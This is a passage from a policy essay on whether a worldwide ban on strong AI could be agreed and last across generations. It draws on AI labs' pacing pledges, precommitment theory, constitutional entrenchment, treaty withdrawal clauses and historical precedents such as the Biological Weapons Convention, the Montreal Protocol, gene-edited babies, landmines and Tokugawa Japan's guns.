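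The letter does explain why nobody slows down now. As The Decoder summarises it, every company and country is under pressure not to do so alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The situation may be a stag hunt rather than the prisoner's dilemma in that headline, and the letter is compatible with either. Players in a prisoner's dilemma would want tools for punishing cheats, while players in a stag hunt would want tools for confirming that the others had stopped.

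Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, that AI companies must slow down, but he said this did not mean halting training or technical progress. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

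The slower pace he proposes is still fast. Common Dreams reports that he suggested companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, and that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. For now, Anthropic has promised to wait only 14 days with each new frontier model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 85 kilometres an hour instead of 90, when the driver ought to stop.

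Amodei gives three reasons for not stopping: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Only the first reason depends on what others do. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, and presumes that he would not.

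If Mowshowitz is right, neither game describes Amodei's position. In both, each player would rather everyone stopped than everyone raced. Someone who prefers to keep building even if all the others would stop is in what game theorists call *deadlock*. Inspectors and trust would not bring him to agree; he would have to change his mind about the dangers or the benefits. A government could still force his company to stop, possibly for reasons he doesn't share.

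### What the governments say

The American government is not trying to compel anyone to stop. Trump has made winning the AI race against China a top national priority, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), and in September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. His officials have been stricter in practice. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its abilities to be similar. These measures restricted who could use finished models, so they are weak evidence of whether the government would forbid companies to train better ones. But they show that the government can overrule companies when it sees a threat to security.

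Beijing's view matters just as much and is harder to judge. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. A hotline could help the two countries build trust, but it doesn't oblige either of them to slow down. Opponents of a ban cite a plan announced by Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, to develop superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. As Roussel and colleagues recount, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used this plan to argue that if the United States stopped alone, it would hand China an enormous advantage. The plan is evidence of one company's ambitions, but it doesn't show what the Chinese government would do if the United States offered to stop too.

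The British government, which declined to back Sobel's bill, has become more worried about AI but still does not support a ban. In September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that Britain should be a country that "develops, deploys, and benefits from the most advanced AI". PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reports that in October he was looking for a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism".

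On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned a parliamentary committee that AI was nearing a dangerous tipping point. Britain's AI Security Institute had advised him that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, though it was highly uncertain about this. It also saw "no reliable evidence" that present safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. Its core principle, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, is that humans must always retain control over AI systems. That would rule out strong AI only if nobody could control it.

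### What the public says

Polls show a lot of worry, but they measure different things. Roussel and colleagues say that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated the Future of Life Institute's finding that 64% of Americans want superintelligence to wait until it is safe. But the Reuters/Ipsos poll, from May 2023, found that 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future, which is a belief about danger rather than a view on what to forbid. Roussel and colleagues also cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction, and a finding that about 60% supported the six-month pause the institute had called for.

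Someone could hold all these opinions and still want their country to race if China did. To find out which game voters think they are in, a pollster would have to ask each of them both whether their country should stop if its rivals stopped and whether it should stop if they didn't.

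## Can one generation bind the next?

If every government agreed tomorrow never to build strong AI, people who had no part in the agreement would soon be in charge of it. The founders of a ban could try to make their successors keep it even if those successors no longer wanted to. This is *precommitment*, or self-binding, and the usual example is Ulysses. He wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he plugged his crew's ears with wax and had them tie him to the mast and ignore any order to release him. When he heard the song, he begged them to untie him, but they kept rowing.

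The social theorist Jon Elster built a theory of imperfect rationality around this story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). He says people bind themselves when they make one decision now to make it more likely that they will carry out another later. The first decision has to start a causal process in the outside world, so merely resolving to be strong doesn't count. Ulysses met this condition by relying on a rope and a crew who couldn't hear the song.

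A society has no such crew, because the judges, police and inspectors who are supposed to enforce a ban belong to the society too and hear what everyone else hears. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron saw a similar weakness in simpler arrangements. A drinker who gives his car keys to a friend is relying on what the friend decides at midnight, though the friend can at least stay sober. One state can ask other states to hold it to a promise, but a worldwide ban would have no outside states to enforce it.

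A society's successors are also different people from its founders. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to his later book, *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) says that he changed his mind about constitutions, largely because Jens Arup Seip, a Norwegian historian, had objected that people in politics only ever try to bind others, never themselves. Elster found this too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that constitution-making is essentially self-binding. Ulysses tied himself up, he points out, but he also put wax in the rowers' ears. The founders of a permanent ban would do both. They would give up strong AI themselves and also take the choice away from people not yet born. (Whether that is fair to those people is a separate question.)

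*Ulysses Unbound* (Pelc 2026), an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In the poem, the earlier Ulysses has warned them that the later one will not be himself. An inspector in 2090 would have a harder time telling whether a government that wanted to lift the ban had lost its judgment or had learned something the founders didn't know.

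### When the best plan stops being the best

A plan is *time-inconsistent* if it is best when people make it but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that even a well-meaning government with accurate foresight can face this problem. One of its examples is a flood plain where nobody ought to build houses. The government's best plan is to announce that it will never pay for dams there, so that people stay away. But once people have built houses, the government's best choice is to pay for the dams. People can see this in advance, so they build the houses. *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (Stokey, 2003) emphasises that this result is surprising because it holds even if all households are identical and have no conflict of interest.

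Something similar can happen between generations. The economists Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak described in 1968 how generations would behave if each cared about its descendants, but less than about itself. Suppose that building strong AI would bring the generation that builds it a benefit of 10 and do later generations harm worth 20, and that each generation counts other people's gains and losses at 30% of its own. For the living, building is worth

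10 − 0.3 × 20 = 4,

so they want to build. But when they consider whether the next generation should build, they discount the benefit as well as the harm, and the answer is

0.3 × (10 − 20) = −3.

Every generation would therefore like a ban that starts with the next one, much as Seip would have expected.

A generation that chooses not to build strong AI itself must think the harm is greater than 10/0.3, or about 33. If the next generation has the same values but estimates the harm at 20, it will build strong AI.

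Later generations may well conclude that the people who banned strong AI exaggerated its danger. Those who imposed the ban would have feared the technology, perhaps because they had lived through frightening incidents. If the ban worked, their grandchildren would have seen no disaster, but they would know people dying of diseases that strong AI might have cured.

Binding a later generation goes beyond Kydland and Prescott's problem, which arises even when nobody changes their mind. Heirs may also care about different things or know more than the founders did. The founders would presumably want their heirs to keep the ban when they are only tempted to build strong AI, but to lift it if they really do know more. It is hard to write a law that distinguishes between the two cases, because heirs who want to build will believe that they know more.

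### What law can do

According to Elster's chapter *Ulysses Revisited*, people restrict their own choices by removing options, penalizing them, delaying access to them, or keeping themselves from knowing that the options exist. The machine-breakers of Erewhon tried to remove the option and keep people from knowing about it. A parliament that bans strong AI relies mostly on penalties and delay. It can threaten builders with prison and make the ban slow to repeal.

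An ordinary law does very little to delay a later legislature. In Britain the problem is worse, because under parliamentary sovereignty no Parliament can bind its successors. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 required the votes of two-thirds of all MPs for most early elections. On 28 October 2019 the government asked for an early election and got 299 votes, far short of the 434 it needed. The next day it introduced a short bill that set an election date and needed only a simple majority. The bill got 438 votes in the Commons, which would have met the two-thirds threshold anyway, and was law by the end of the week. If Parliament passed Sobel's bill with a clause requiring a two-thirds vote for repeal, a later Parliament could get round the clause in the same way.

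Countries with written constitutions can do more by *entrenching* a ban, which means making it harder to repeal than ordinary law, usually by requiring more votes. Entrenchment protects a ban well against temporary swings in opinion but poorly against a lasting change. Suppose that support for lifting the ban varies from one generation to the next around an average of 40%, with a standard deviation of ten points, and that each generation votes once. Under simple majority rule, each generation has a 16% chance of lifting the ban, and the chance that at least one of the first ten does is 82%. If repeal takes two-thirds, those figures drop to 0.4% and 4%. But if average support rises to 60%, the chance of repeal within ten generations is 95% even under the two-thirds rule.

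The American ban on alcohol is an example of such a change. The Eighteenth Amendment took effect in 1920, and repealing it required the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. In 1930 one of its champions, Senator Morris Sheppard, said that repeal was as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail, but the country repealed the amendment three years later.

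Some rules can never be repealed. *Ulysses Unbound* quotes Spinoza on the Persians, whose kings could not revoke a law once they had established it. The biblical story he refers to shows a danger of this practice. Advisers trick King Darius into signing a decree that condemns his favourite official, Daniel, and although the king spends all day trying to save Daniel, he has to throw him to the lions.

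The best-known modern version is Article 79(3) of Germany's constitution of 1949, the "eternity clause". It forbids amendments that affect certain principles, including human dignity, democracy and the division of the country into federal states. The drafters had a recent reason to distrust large majorities. In 1933 the German parliament had voted, by the two-thirds majority that the constitution required, to let Hitler's government make laws by itself.

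A country could protect a ban on strong AI in the same way, and nobody could lawfully repeal it as long as courts and officials obeyed the constitution. But people can replace a whole constitution. Under Article 146 of Germany's constitution, the present one will cease to apply when a constitution freely chosen by the German people takes effect. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court left open whether the protected principles would bind even the people who write that new constitution. Judges would also have to decide what counted as strong AI, and a court that wanted to allow a system could rule that it fell just short.

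In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, the political theorist Stephen Holmes (1988) defends the authority of old constitutions over living people. He compares constitutional rules to rules of grammar, which let people say things they otherwise couldn't. Later generations benefit from inheriting a settled way to hold elections and pass laws, since they don't have to agree on one before they can decide anything else. This is a good argument for passing on a procedure for deciding about strong AI, but a much weaker one for a permanent ban, which takes that decision away from later generations.

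### The exits in treaties

Most arms treaties let members withdraw. Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, allows a member to leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain what the events are, but it alone judges whether they are serious enough. The Biological Weapons Convention has no end date but contains nearly the same clause, and several European states have recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty under its withdrawal clause.

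The Non-Proliferation Treaty also had an initial term of 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed time. In May 1995 they extended it indefinitely, without a vote and alongside promises about disarmament and regular reviews. This is encouraging for supporters of a ban, because most of the officials who chose to keep the treaty had not negotiated it. The treaty now has no end date, but each member can still leave.

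North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. It announced its withdrawal in March 1993, then suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced again that it was leaving, and claimed that it had to give only the one remaining day of notice. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Other members have never agreed on whether it left lawfully.

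A treaty could omit an exit clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, members generally cannot leave such a treaty unless they meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. North Korea tested this rule in 1997, when it tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The United Nations replied that it could not leave without the consent of all the other members. North Korea is still bound by the covenant, but in 2014 a United Nations inquiry found that its government was committing crimes against humanity.

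An exit clause would be especially dangerous in a treaty on strong AI if members kept large stocks of chips at home under inspection. A state could obey every rule for years, give notice, send the inspectors away and start training with hardware it already had. North Korea did roughly this with plutonium. Leaving out the exit clause would make it illegal for the state to do this, but the state would still have the chips.

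### How long do constitutions last?

The political scientists Zachary Elkins and James Melton and the legal scholar Tom Ginsburg collected data on the national constitutions of independent states since 1789. Only half of all constitutions last more than nineteen years, according to the Cline Center's account of their book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*. The publisher's description says nine years, which may be a misprint or may exclude constitutions that are still in force.

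If constitutions have a median life of nineteen years and a constant risk of ending, each has about a 3.6% chance of ending in any given year and a 3% chance of lasting a century. Constitutions last longer in rich, stable regions. Brian Christopher Jones, using later data from the same research project, counted 95 constitutions in Western Europe and North America that lasted 43 years on average. At a constant risk, each would have a 10% chance of lasting a century. But a treaty needs many countries at once. If twenty members each had a 3.6% annual risk, at least one of them would replace its constitution in about half of all years.

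These lifespans are only a rough guide to how long a ban would last. Drafters could copy the ban into a new constitution, or it could be repealed while the old constitution survived, as the American ban on alcohol was. But the lifespans do suggest that a legal provision meant to last "for ever" usually lasts a few decades.

Their earlier paper, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), found that wars and other crises destabilise constitutions and identified ambitious leaders as a main threat. Either could also end a ban on strong AI. For example, a president at war might badly want the technology and have the power to set the ban aside.

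Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions tend to last longer if they are detailed, fairly easy to amend, and involve many groups in drafting. The finding about amendment should worry anyone who wants to entrench a ban as deeply as possible. If people can't change a rule they have come to hate, they may get rid of the whole document, including its provisions for inspectors and reporting duties.

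### A promise that lasted 29 months

Anthropic's safety policy is a recent, small-scale example of self-binding. Under the first version, from September 2023, the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*) if its safety procedures fell behind. The company dropped this pledge in February 2026.

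The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), commits the company to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level can already make such a case, it will delay until it is at least as safe as they are. Otherwise it may continue. The company argues that if it paused while less careful developers continued, they would determine how fast AI advances and the world could be less safe. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also attributes the change to ambiguous test results and a political climate hostile to regulation.

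In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, uses Elster's image, regretting that people saw the old policy as "binding ourselves to the mast". He thinks a rigid commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing if it rests on good predictions, but otherwise makes it harder to do the right thing. He has come to think that good binding commitments are harder to write than he had supposed in a field that changes as fast as AI. He wants it to be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, without making every change hard. That is reasonable, but the people who decide whether the reasons are good are the people the policy was meant to restrain.

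Anthropic's pledge had always allowed for exceptions. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version let the company relax its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and that the second widened this exception to cover cases where competitors were about to reach dangerous capabilities without equivalent protections. But many people outside the company had believed in the pledge. A commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled that employees had told him, in almost every conversation on the subject, to hold Anthropic to it. Mowshowitz reports that some critics now consider such promises from AI companies worthless.

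Williams and Freund describe another problem that a legal ban might share. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher level of danger would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. Similarly, if a government that had banned strong AI wanted to keep a useful system, its experts could come under pressure to find that the system didn't quite match human abilities. The ban could then fail without anyone repealing it.

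One company's policy is limited evidence about what states can do. Anthropic's board could change the policy whenever it liked, and no court or treaty partner could object. The company was also restraining itself while its rivals went ahead, a situation that a worldwide ban is meant to prevent. But its task was easier than a nation's in one way, because only 29 months had passed and many of the same people were still there.

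Anthropic paused even after dropping its promise to do so. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and in November it paused the general release of new advanced models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports. Its shares had begun trading on the stock market eleven days earlier, so its owners now include many people who never made the original pledge and may not share the reasons for it.

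### Keeping a rule without force

People often obey old rules that nobody could enforce. The economist Jacques Crémer offered one explanation in 1986, in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*. He imagined an organisation that never ends but whose members come and go. Those about to leave have no selfish reason to work hard. Younger members do, because if they shirk, the people who join after them will refuse to work for them.

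A ban could survive in the same way if each generation supported its elders only when they had kept the ban. Suppose that supporting the old lowers a generation's payoff by 1 while it is young, that receiving support adds 5 when it is old, and that building strong AI would add 2. A generation that keeps the ban and supports its elders gets 5 − 1 = 4. One that builds strong AI and neglects its elders gets only 2, because the next generation won't support it. So each generation keeps the ban, even if it cares nothing about people born in the distant future. Each needs to think only about the next generation, and the arrangement can in principle continue forever.

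A generation that suspects its successors will not reward it has no reason to comply, and neither does any earlier generation that foresees this. The reward also has to exceed the value of strong AI, so in this example a generation would build it if it were worth more than 4. Strong AI would also weaken the punishment, because people who owned machines that could grow food, nurse the sick and run the economy might not care whether the young supported them.

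*Cooperating with the Future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) tested what people do when the next generation can't reward them. Groups of players took what they liked from a common pool, which refilled for the next group only if they had not taken too much. When each player decided alone, a minority nearly always took so much that the pool ran out. When the group decided by a binding vote, the pool usually lasted. Most players were willing to leave something for strangers, but they needed a way to restrain the few who weren't. The stakes were small and the later groups arrived within days, so we can't infer much from the result about how long such goodwill would last.

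A *taboo* can also carry a rule forward, because people who hold one don't calculate whether to break it. They learn as children that decent people don't do such things. Taboos can last a long time, but can collapse when a competitor seems to do better without them. Eating beef was widely taboo in Japan for centuries, under Buddhist influence and after imperial edicts going back to 675. In 1872, while his government was copying the Western powers it feared, the Meiji emperor let it be known that he ate beef, and it soon became fashionable. A taboo on strong AI would have a further difficulty, since people would probably use weaker AI every day and might feel no horror at a slightly better version.

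Founders can instead pass on their reasons and hope that these persuade. The most elaborate plan for doing this was made for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, where the United States buries radioactive waste from its weapons programme in a bed of salt. Federal rules require markers to warn people away, and planners have used a period of 10,000 years, about twice as long as writing has existed. In the early 1990s Sandia National Laboratories asked thirteen experts, including linguists, an anthropologist and an astronomer, to design the markers. One message they wanted to convey was "This place is not a place of honor." They proposed giant earthworks and fields of stone spikes that would look threatening to someone who could not read the writing, along with faces showing horror and texts in several languages, ranging from a bare warning to a full scientific explanation.

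Nobody has built the full set of markers, because the site is still accepting waste, so there is no evidence yet that they would work. They are also meant to stop people from drilling into the waste by accident, and anyone who understood the warning would have little reason to continue. But a future builder of strong AI would know what it was and want it for that reason. A warning that strong AI could overpower governments might even attract someone who wanted to overpower one.

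The semiotician Thomas Sebeok doubted that any single message could last 10,000 years. In a 1984 report on nuclear waste, he suggested a relay of messages, each needing to last only about three generations and including a request to renew it for the next three. He also wanted an "atomic priesthood" to keep people aware of the danger through ritual and legend. If each stage lasted a century, a warning would need a hundred renewals to cover 10,000 years. If each renewal had a 99% chance of success, the chance that all of them would succeed is 37%.

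People are more likely to keep a rule they inherit when the danger recurs. In the Japanese village of Aneyoshi, survivors of the 1933 tsunami put up a stone warning their descendants not to build below it. The villagers obeyed, and the 2011 tsunami stopped short of their houses. Elsewhere on the same coast, people built below many of the old stones. Aneyoshi had lost nearly everyone to tsunamis twice within forty years, and people still told their children about it. A ban on strong AI that was never breached would leave no such memories. Its founders could pass on records of smaller accidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, but by 2090 the software of 2026 may seem too primitive to frighten anyone.

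## Has humanity ever given up a technology for good?

People who think a ban on strong AI could last often say that humanity has refused powerful technologies before. Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates*, lists human cloning, heritable changes to human genes, eugenics and advanced biological weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the example of nuclear fission. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, they add that the United States also restricts new drugs, house-building and even hairdressing, often more than they think it should. These rules show that governments can hold back almost any activity, but the restricted activities still continue. A better precedent for "never" would be a technology that people wanted and could have had, but went without. Four modern prohibitions come fairly close to that standard, and many people believe that Japan met it by giving up guns.

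### Biological weapons

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or transfer biological weapons. A British draft would also have banned research and provided for on-site inspections. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the United States and the Soviet Union deleted both provisions when they negotiated the final text. The two governments then submitted identical drafts, and both became depositaries, responsible for keeping the treaty's official documents (*Biological Weapons Convention*, encyclopedia article).

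At the end of 1971, after the text of the Biological Weapons Convention had been agreed, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union was therefore breaking the convention from the day it took effect in March 1975. Chas (2022) describes a hidden network of laboratories, test sites and factories under Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a commercial enterprise. The programme employed up to 65,000 people and could make 90 to 100 tons of weaponised smallpox a year.

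The United States gave up its biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because it already had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons too and should have had little reason to want biological ones, but its government seems to have believed that the Americans were lying. In a book summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas partly blame this belief on an American deception campaign of the late 1960s, which falsely implied that the United States had a secret programme. They call the campaign "a horrendous mistake". Without inspections, Soviet officials who suspected cheating had no good way to find out that they were wrong.

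No one else had a good way to find out about them either. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders who doubted this could not disprove it. The proof came from people who had worked in the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its main institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989, and his account led George Bush, Margaret Thatcher and John Major to confront Mikhail Gorbachev, according to his obituary in The Guardian (2001). Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected in 1992, and Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

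By then the breach had lasted about seventeen years. Outsiders still don't know whether it ended completely. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the situation in the former Soviet Union "ambiguous and unsatisfactory" and think Russia may have kept parts of the programme. Negotiations on an inspection system collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. The convention now binds 189 states but still has no independent inspection body (Prior 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*).

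The convention has had some value. Most members have probably obeyed it, and as far as anyone knows, none has used biological weapons in a major war. The world could also tolerate learning the truth late, because smallpox harms nobody while it is locked in a freezer. But a strong AI system that ran in secret for fourteen years before an engineer defected might do intolerable harm in that time.

### Ozone-destroying chemicals

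The ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) is much more encouraging. These cheap, stable chemicals went into refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Rich countries stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996, and the rest had to stop by 2010.

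The temptation to cheat was modest. Manufacturers had substitutes, a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change, and members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. But a small chemical plant can make CFC-11, the variety used in foam, and foam makers could save money by buying it. There were probably thousands of potential violators.

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the American government's atmospheric research agency, and his colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than expected. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Eighteen Chinese foam companies then told investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that they used CFC-11. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used readings from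 monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes of the increase in annual emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese authorities stepped up inspections. Global emissions fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their level before the increase.

Scientists took over five years to detect and report this breach, and reversing most of it took about another year. They didn't need China's permission to look, because the wind carried the gas to monitoring stations abroad. But they could locate the source of only about half of the increase, since many parts of the world are too far from a suitable station. The slow response was tolerable because the harm from CFCs builds up over decades. A few years of illegal foam production will probably delay the recovery of the ozone layer only slightly.

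### Gene-edited babies

Changing the genes of a human embryo changes nearly every cell of the resulting child, including the eggs or sperm that pass genes to the next generation. No worldwide treaty forbids this. In 2020, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited it, five of them with exceptions, and none explicitly permitted it. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the AI researcher Grace (2022) finds it notable that countries barely pursue the technology, even though they have no explicit agreement and genetic improvements might make them more competitive.

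In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born the next year. The fathers had HIV, but fertility clinics already knew how to stop them from passing it on, so the medical reasons for the editing were weak. He seems mainly to have wanted to be first, and he had many potential rivals, because any good fertility clinic working with a competent molecular biologist could have tried the same thing.

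Antonio Regalado, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review*, exposed He Jiankui's project after finding documents in a public Chinese register of clinical trials. He Jiankui had been planning to announce it anyway, and he released videos about the twins almost at once. Several American scientists had known something of his plans, but none had warned the public. Because a gene-edited child looks like any other child, a scientist who wanted less attention might have escaped notice, and nobody can be sure that He Jiankui was the only one to create such children.

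A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. For a while the norm against this looked stronger. But in 2025 at least two American companies, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, said they wanted to develop embryo editing to prevent inherited disease. Preventive raised about $30 million. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Sam Altman was among its backers and that it had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. The company said it would not attempt pregnancies unless its research showed that editing was safe.

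The norm was never clearly permanent, so this is not quite a breach. In 2015 an international summit of scientists said it would be irresponsible to edit embryos for pregnancies until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. These conditions are close to the Future of Life Institute's two conditions for lifting a ban on superintelligence. He Jiankui decided for himself that he could go ahead, and a court punished him for it. The companies can say that they are trying to meet the safety condition. If they succeed, the norm will depend on whether people agree that babies should be edited, and some countries may agree much sooner than others.

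### Landmines

The treaty signed in Ottawa in December 1997 forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when somebody steps on or touches them. A mine can cost as little as a few dollars, and almost any army or rebel group can lay one. More than 160 states joined, and they have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. But Russia, China, India and the United States never joined.

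Governments that joined the ban on landmines have rarely used them since. Yemen admitted in 2013 that its forces had laid mines in 2011, during an uprising. Mine use is hard to hide for long because mines stay in the ground and injure people. In Yemen, campaigners had collected evidence from the victims.

The treaty came under greater strain when members began to leave it lawfully. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in the summer of 2025, and their withdrawals took effect over the following winter. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and they had watched Russia use mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. Ukraine declared that it was suspending the treaty. Norway, which also borders Russia, chose to stay.

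The five governments that left had come to think that doing without mines was dangerous, not that mines were less cruel than people had thought in 1997. Some members had given up very little when they joined, because they did not expect to fight a land war and could still use anti-vehicle mines and explosives that a soldier sets off by hand. When the threat grew, these substitutes no longer seemed good enough to the five governments. Dafoe described this mechanism, in which a rival's advantage makes a state reverse its refusal. The first withdrawals came 28 years after the signing. Finland joined and Poland ratified the treaty only in 2012, but for the next twelve years an observer could reasonably have counted all five countries among the treaty's successes.

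### Did Japan give up the gun?

Japan seems to offer a far longer precedent. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, argued that Japan adopted firearms enthusiastically in the sixteenth century, then returned to the sword and used almost no guns for over 200 years after 1637. He wrote that a civilised country "voluntarily chose to give up an advanced military weapon" and succeeded. People who hoped for nuclear disarmament liked this story.

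Historians of Japan mostly reject Perrin's claim that the country gave up guns. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, sets out their objections, which rest on local records that Perrin did not use. In 1588 the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered peasants to surrender their weapons, including firearms, but officials enforced the order mainly against the carrying of swords, to distinguish warriors from everyone else. Peasants kept guns for hunting and for driving animals off their crops. In parts of the Kumamoto domain, they had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, they had more than 1,000, while the warriors there had only 200. One estimate puts the number nationwide at 150,000 to 200,000, and it may be too low.

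The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1867, restricted gun-making. Output at Sakai, one of the main centres, fell from 3,883 guns in 1653 to no more than about 500 a year around 1700. Gunsmiths learned about flintlocks in the 1640s but kept making the older matchlocks. In *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 1)*, the blogger lupusyonderboy suspects that historians have moved too quickly from showing that Perrin was wrong about the causes to denying that Japan abandoned guns at all. The record on production and innovation gives some support to this view, but Japan had not given up guns, because villagers kept thousands of working ones and the rulers made shooting a ceremonial art. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) describes how guns became farm tools for some people and symbols of rank for others.

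The Japanese mainly limited shooting each other. Enomoto reports an informal understanding that lords and protesting peasants would not fire on each other. Villages also decided who could have a gun, and one refused to renew a man's permission because it judged him selfish. This arrangement was impressive, but it restrained the use of something people already had. A comparable arrangement for strong AI would begin after someone had built it.

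Japan also had few rivals during those two centuries. The civil wars were over and the shoguns had cut most foreign contact, so a lord who neglected his guns was unlikely to lose his domain to a neighbour with better ones. By the 1840s, Japanese advisers were warning that coastal defences were inadequate, and the restraint on new weapons ended once Western warships made the danger obvious. Japan's present gun laws come from the American occupation after 1945, though people often trace them to the shoguns.

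### Technologies that people neglected

Five famous cases are a small sample, and people can avoid building something without a treaty. Grace looked for technologies that people had slowed or avoided because of safety or ethical concerns, even though they were probably very valuable. Her list includes nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and human cloning. In another example, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She concludes that economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought".

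She also thinks coordination can be more ordinary than people imagine. Many people find Victorian clothes beautiful, but hardly anyone wears them in the street, even without a treaty against it. People can coordinate by sharing an opinion or a fear of looking odd. She compares an AI system that would destroy whoever built it to a machine that sprays excrement into its owner's eyes, which is so useless that nobody needs a treaty to forbid it. She says somebody might still build such an AI by mistake. Builders also disagree about the danger, so a single optimist could do great damage by going ahead when others would not, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

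AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, from the research group that Grace co-founded, tries to measure the temptation in three cases:

| Technology | Estimated value of what people gave up |
|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives during Covid-19 |

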